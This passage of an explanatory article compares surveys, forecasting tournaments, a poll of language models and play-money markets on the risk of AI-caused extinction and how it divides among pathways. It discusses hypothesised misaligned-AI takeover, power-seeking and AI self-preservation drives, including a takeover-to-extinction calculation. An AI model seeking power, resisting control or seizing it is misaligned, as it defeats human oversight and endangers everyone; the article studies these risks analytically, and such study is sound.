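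The question was also about existential catastrophe, which humanity might survive, so the answers don't show how the risk of extinction is divided among the pathways. Suppose misaligned AI causes 50% of existential catastrophes and kills everyone in 25% of those, while war causes 10% and kills everyone in 5% of those. Misaligned AI would then cause five times as many catastrophes as war but 25 times as many extinctions.

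### Later attempts to divide the risk

The closest thing to an update is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much broader study that questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each kind of risk would cause a catastrophe within five years, first if companies and governments carried on as they were, and then if they took cost-effective precautions. They could revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasoning. The table shows the categories closest to the pathways compared here.

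| Category | Closest pathway | Current practices | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Several | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | War or deliberate misuse | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Gradual disempowerment, in part | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | Seizure of power by misaligned AI | 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Race between companies or states | 17% | 7% |

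These percentages are high because the bar for a catastrophe is low. More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or lasting authoritarian rule would each count. With precautions in place, the experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 9% for misalignment. That ranking is reasonable if an economic crisis can qualify without killing anyone, but it doesn't show which of the two is more likely to cause human extinction.

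The order of the five categories is also uncertain. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities runs from about 17% to 26%, which overlaps with the interval for competitive dynamics, about 12% to 22%. Experts rated only the subjects they said they knew, so the figures come from different groups of people. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as racing that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, so the categories can overlap. A disaster caused by a misaligned AI that a company rushed to release would fit both of the last two rows and probably the first.

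The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers much smaller disasters. It reports answers that AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and members of the public gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. This ranking is a poor guide to what could cause extinction, because an event such as a power grid failure could easily kill 50 people without threatening humanity's survival.

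Evidence on rapid self-improvement comes from an older and larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted in the autumn of 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey presented the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and the median respondent thought it had a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. But respondents thought a very fast takeoff was unlikely. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of outdoing them at every task, rising to 60% within thirty years. They were also fairly sceptical about power-seeking, rating it the least likely of eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043.

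### What language models answer

The most lopsided result comes from a survey of language models. In November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, a question taken from the 2023 survey. Kauk also asked each model to pick the most likely main cause from a list of four. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of answers, an AI race for 10%, organisational failures for about 1%, and malicious use for almost none.

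The models' answers are weak evidence about the pathways, because the models learned about the subject from human writing. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Their estimates of the total risk also varied much less than those of human researchers who had answered the same question. The middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers gave between 0% and 70%. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, and that people who consult AI may hear of a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

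More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% among the cheapest models to about 13% among the most expensive. This might reflect some understanding of what AI systems can do, or only differences in training.

The answer options were too broad to distinguish the pathways, however accurate the forecasters were. The AI race option, which received 10%, included automated war, companies replacing workers until society depends on AI, and evolutionary pressures that displace humanity. Four of the six pathways could therefore fall under that option.

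### A market that nobody can win

Kendiukhov's market "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?" is on Manifold, where people bet with play money. In an undated post, Kendiukhov reported that the leading option was the "slow squeeze" on resources, followed by an engineered pandemic. The slow squeeze differs from the common picture of a sudden attack, and the bettors have presumably thought about the question more than most people.

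However, traders in this market can't profit by buying a mispriced answer and waiting for the outcome, and that incentive is what makes prediction markets useful. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to pay or be paid, and if it doesn't, there will be no correct answer to pay out on. A trader who is certain that the answer is a pandemic can profit only by reselling at a higher price, so it makes sense to bet on what other traders will come to believe.

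A reader of Kendiukhov's post therefore described such markets as "mana-weighted polls", in which people with more mana have more votes. Kendiukhov also noted that many of the markets had little trading, which means one determined person can move the price.

Markets on whether AI will kill everyone by a given date have a different problem. Traders who correctly bet on extinction can never collect, unlike those who correctly bet on survival, and this tends to push the price below the probability that traders assign to extinction. Manifold uses play money, so many people there may answer honestly anyway, in which case its markets work as surveys.

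### Estimates of the total risk

Estimates of the total risk are far more common than estimates by pathway, but different groups have estimated different outcomes. The table lists several recent and historical estimates of the total risk and the outcome each group considered.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, May–June 2026, assuming slow AI progress | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
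| The same experts, assuming rapid AI progress | The same | 2100 | 10% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Experts on various global risks, 2022 | Extinction, from any cause | 2100 | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction, from any cause | 2100 | 1% |

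Only the last two rows are about extinction alone. The first two, from the Forecasting Research Institute panel, concern a far smaller disaster, the death of more than 10% of people within five years. Extinction within five years would also meet that definition, so the median expert's probability of sudden extinction by AI this century should be no higher than 10%, even if progress is rapid. This limit doesn't apply to slow pathways, because a population that dwindles over centuries through falling births would never meet the five-year definition.

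The panel's estimates also rise sharply with AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median estimate by 2050 is 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one, and the estimate by 2100 is also five times as high in the rapid scenario. Experts explained that fast progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, which supports the view of rapid self-improvement as a contributing condition. But the scenarios also differ in how capable AI becomes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of speed. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one killed 10% of humanity.

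The safety leaders, who were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, gave answers ranging from 5% to 95%. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about and would mostly come through later events, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. In the same survey, 73% wanted the field to devote more resources to preventing people from using AI to seize power, while opinion leaned slightly towards devoting less to preventing takeover by misaligned AI. These answers concern where extra effort would help, so someone could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think it already gets enough attention.

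The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament that produced the 2022 figures. The tournament used the 5,000-person threshold for extinction and, according to Hadshar, had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, about five times their figure for nuclear war and 38 times their figure for engineered pathogens. The experts' figure for AI was roughly 3%. Both groups considered AI the biggest single extinction threat, but they did not divide that threat into pathways.

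Individuals' public estimates are even harder to compare, because p(doom) has no agreed meaning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that Elon Musk's p(doom) is about 20% and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, gives 10–20% but told CNN that any such estimate is a wild guess.

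### Converting takeover into extinction

Some of these differences shrink once the estimates refer to the same outcome. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gives about a 35% chance of an AI takeover within the next ten years. Shlegeris also mostly agrees with Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of killing everyone. Together these give:

0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, or about 9%

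Reporting the 35% as a probability of extinction would overstate Shlegeris's view about fourfold. The 9% includes extinctions that take longer than ten years, because Greenblatt allows 300 years for the deaths that follow a takeover. It also leaves out extinction without a takeover, such as from a war that people fight with AI.

The result is only as reliable as the estimate of how likely a takeover is to kill everyone. If that chance were 10%, the result would be 3.5%, and at 50% it would be 17.5%. Greenblatt and Shlegeris both work at Redwood Research, so Shlegeris's agreement is not an independent check. The safety leaders' 25% can't be converted this way, because nobody asked them how to split it between disempowerment and extinction.

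### Why experts disagree

*Various AI doom pathways (and how likely they are)* points to a survey in which experts' estimates formed two clusters, and suggests that people are using fundamentally different methods, not just disagreeing about details. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, found a similar split in a survey of 111 AI experts. One group tended to see future AI as a controllable tool, and was more likely to believe that AI won't have goals of its own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that people might fail to control, and expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation.

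Whether people see AI as a tool or an agent affects which pathways they find plausible, as well as how likely they think extinction is overall. People who see it as a tool may still fear its use in war or its deliberate misuse, while those who see it as an agent may think of a takeover first. A survey that measures only p(doom) would miss this difference.

The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the arguments. About 63% of Field's respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main arguments for expecting AI to seek power. Field suggests that safety researchers should explain such basic concepts better. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety. The sample was also small and included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

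Discussion has done little to narrow the gap between concerned and sceptical participants. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed about the risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Few people changed their minds in the 2022 tournament either, even though it paid them for persuading others. Some participants later blamed the format, which had them argue in comment threads with teams of mostly anonymous strangers. They often waited so long for a reply that they had forgotten their own reasoning.

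### Who answers and how they are asked

People who already worry about AI are more likely to answer surveys about its dangers, which can greatly raise the estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University before a discussion of the subject. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, whereas AI researchers had given a median of 5% on a similar question two years earlier. Slight differences in wording and the difference in timing may explain some of the gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk.

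Expert samples have milder versions of the same problem. Grace and colleagues received replies from only 15% of the researchers they contacted, and Field from only 10%. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One participant in the online discussion of the results estimated that half of the experts had dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A critic of the safety leaders' survey objected that the organisers had invited people who shared an outlook, shown them memos by prominent members of the same group, and presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

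How a question is asked can affect estimates more than who answers it. The 2022 tournament's organisers also asked members of the public about existential risk. Those who gave percentages had a median estimate of 5%. Those who gave odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, had a median of about 1 in 15 million, some 750,000 times lower. It is unclear how much of the difference came from using odds and how much from the examples. Such changes would probably affect experts with settled opinions less, though nobody has shown how much less.

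In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. For the same reason, a survey that describes a takeover vividly and a slow economic decline in a few dry words could make takeover look like the most likely pathway.

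The categories also overlap, so a disaster that needs both a race and misalignment can count fully towards each. If respondents must choose one cause, the percentages add up to 100%, but the result depends on whether they name the first cause in the chain or the last.

### Forecasts without feedback

Nobody can improve at predicting extinction by checking forecasts against outcomes, as weather forecasters do, and even long survival would hardly settle the argument between the concerned and sceptical groups. If the concerned group's 20% were spread as a constant risk over the rest of the century, it would be about 0.3% a year, which gives a 97% probability of ten years without a catastrophe. The sceptical group would consider that outcome almost certain, so a decade without a catastrophe would give very little reason to favour either group.

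In a later report on the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 predictions about nearer events whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. These results give no reason to favor either the experts' estimates of extinction risk or the superforecasters' much lower ones.

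Both groups had underestimated AI progress. If faster progress makes catastrophe more likely, as the 2026 panel believes, this is a reason to raise both groups' estimates somewhat. It is less clear how to divide the added risk among the pathways, because rapid progress could both bring a misaligned takeover closer and frighten states into a war.
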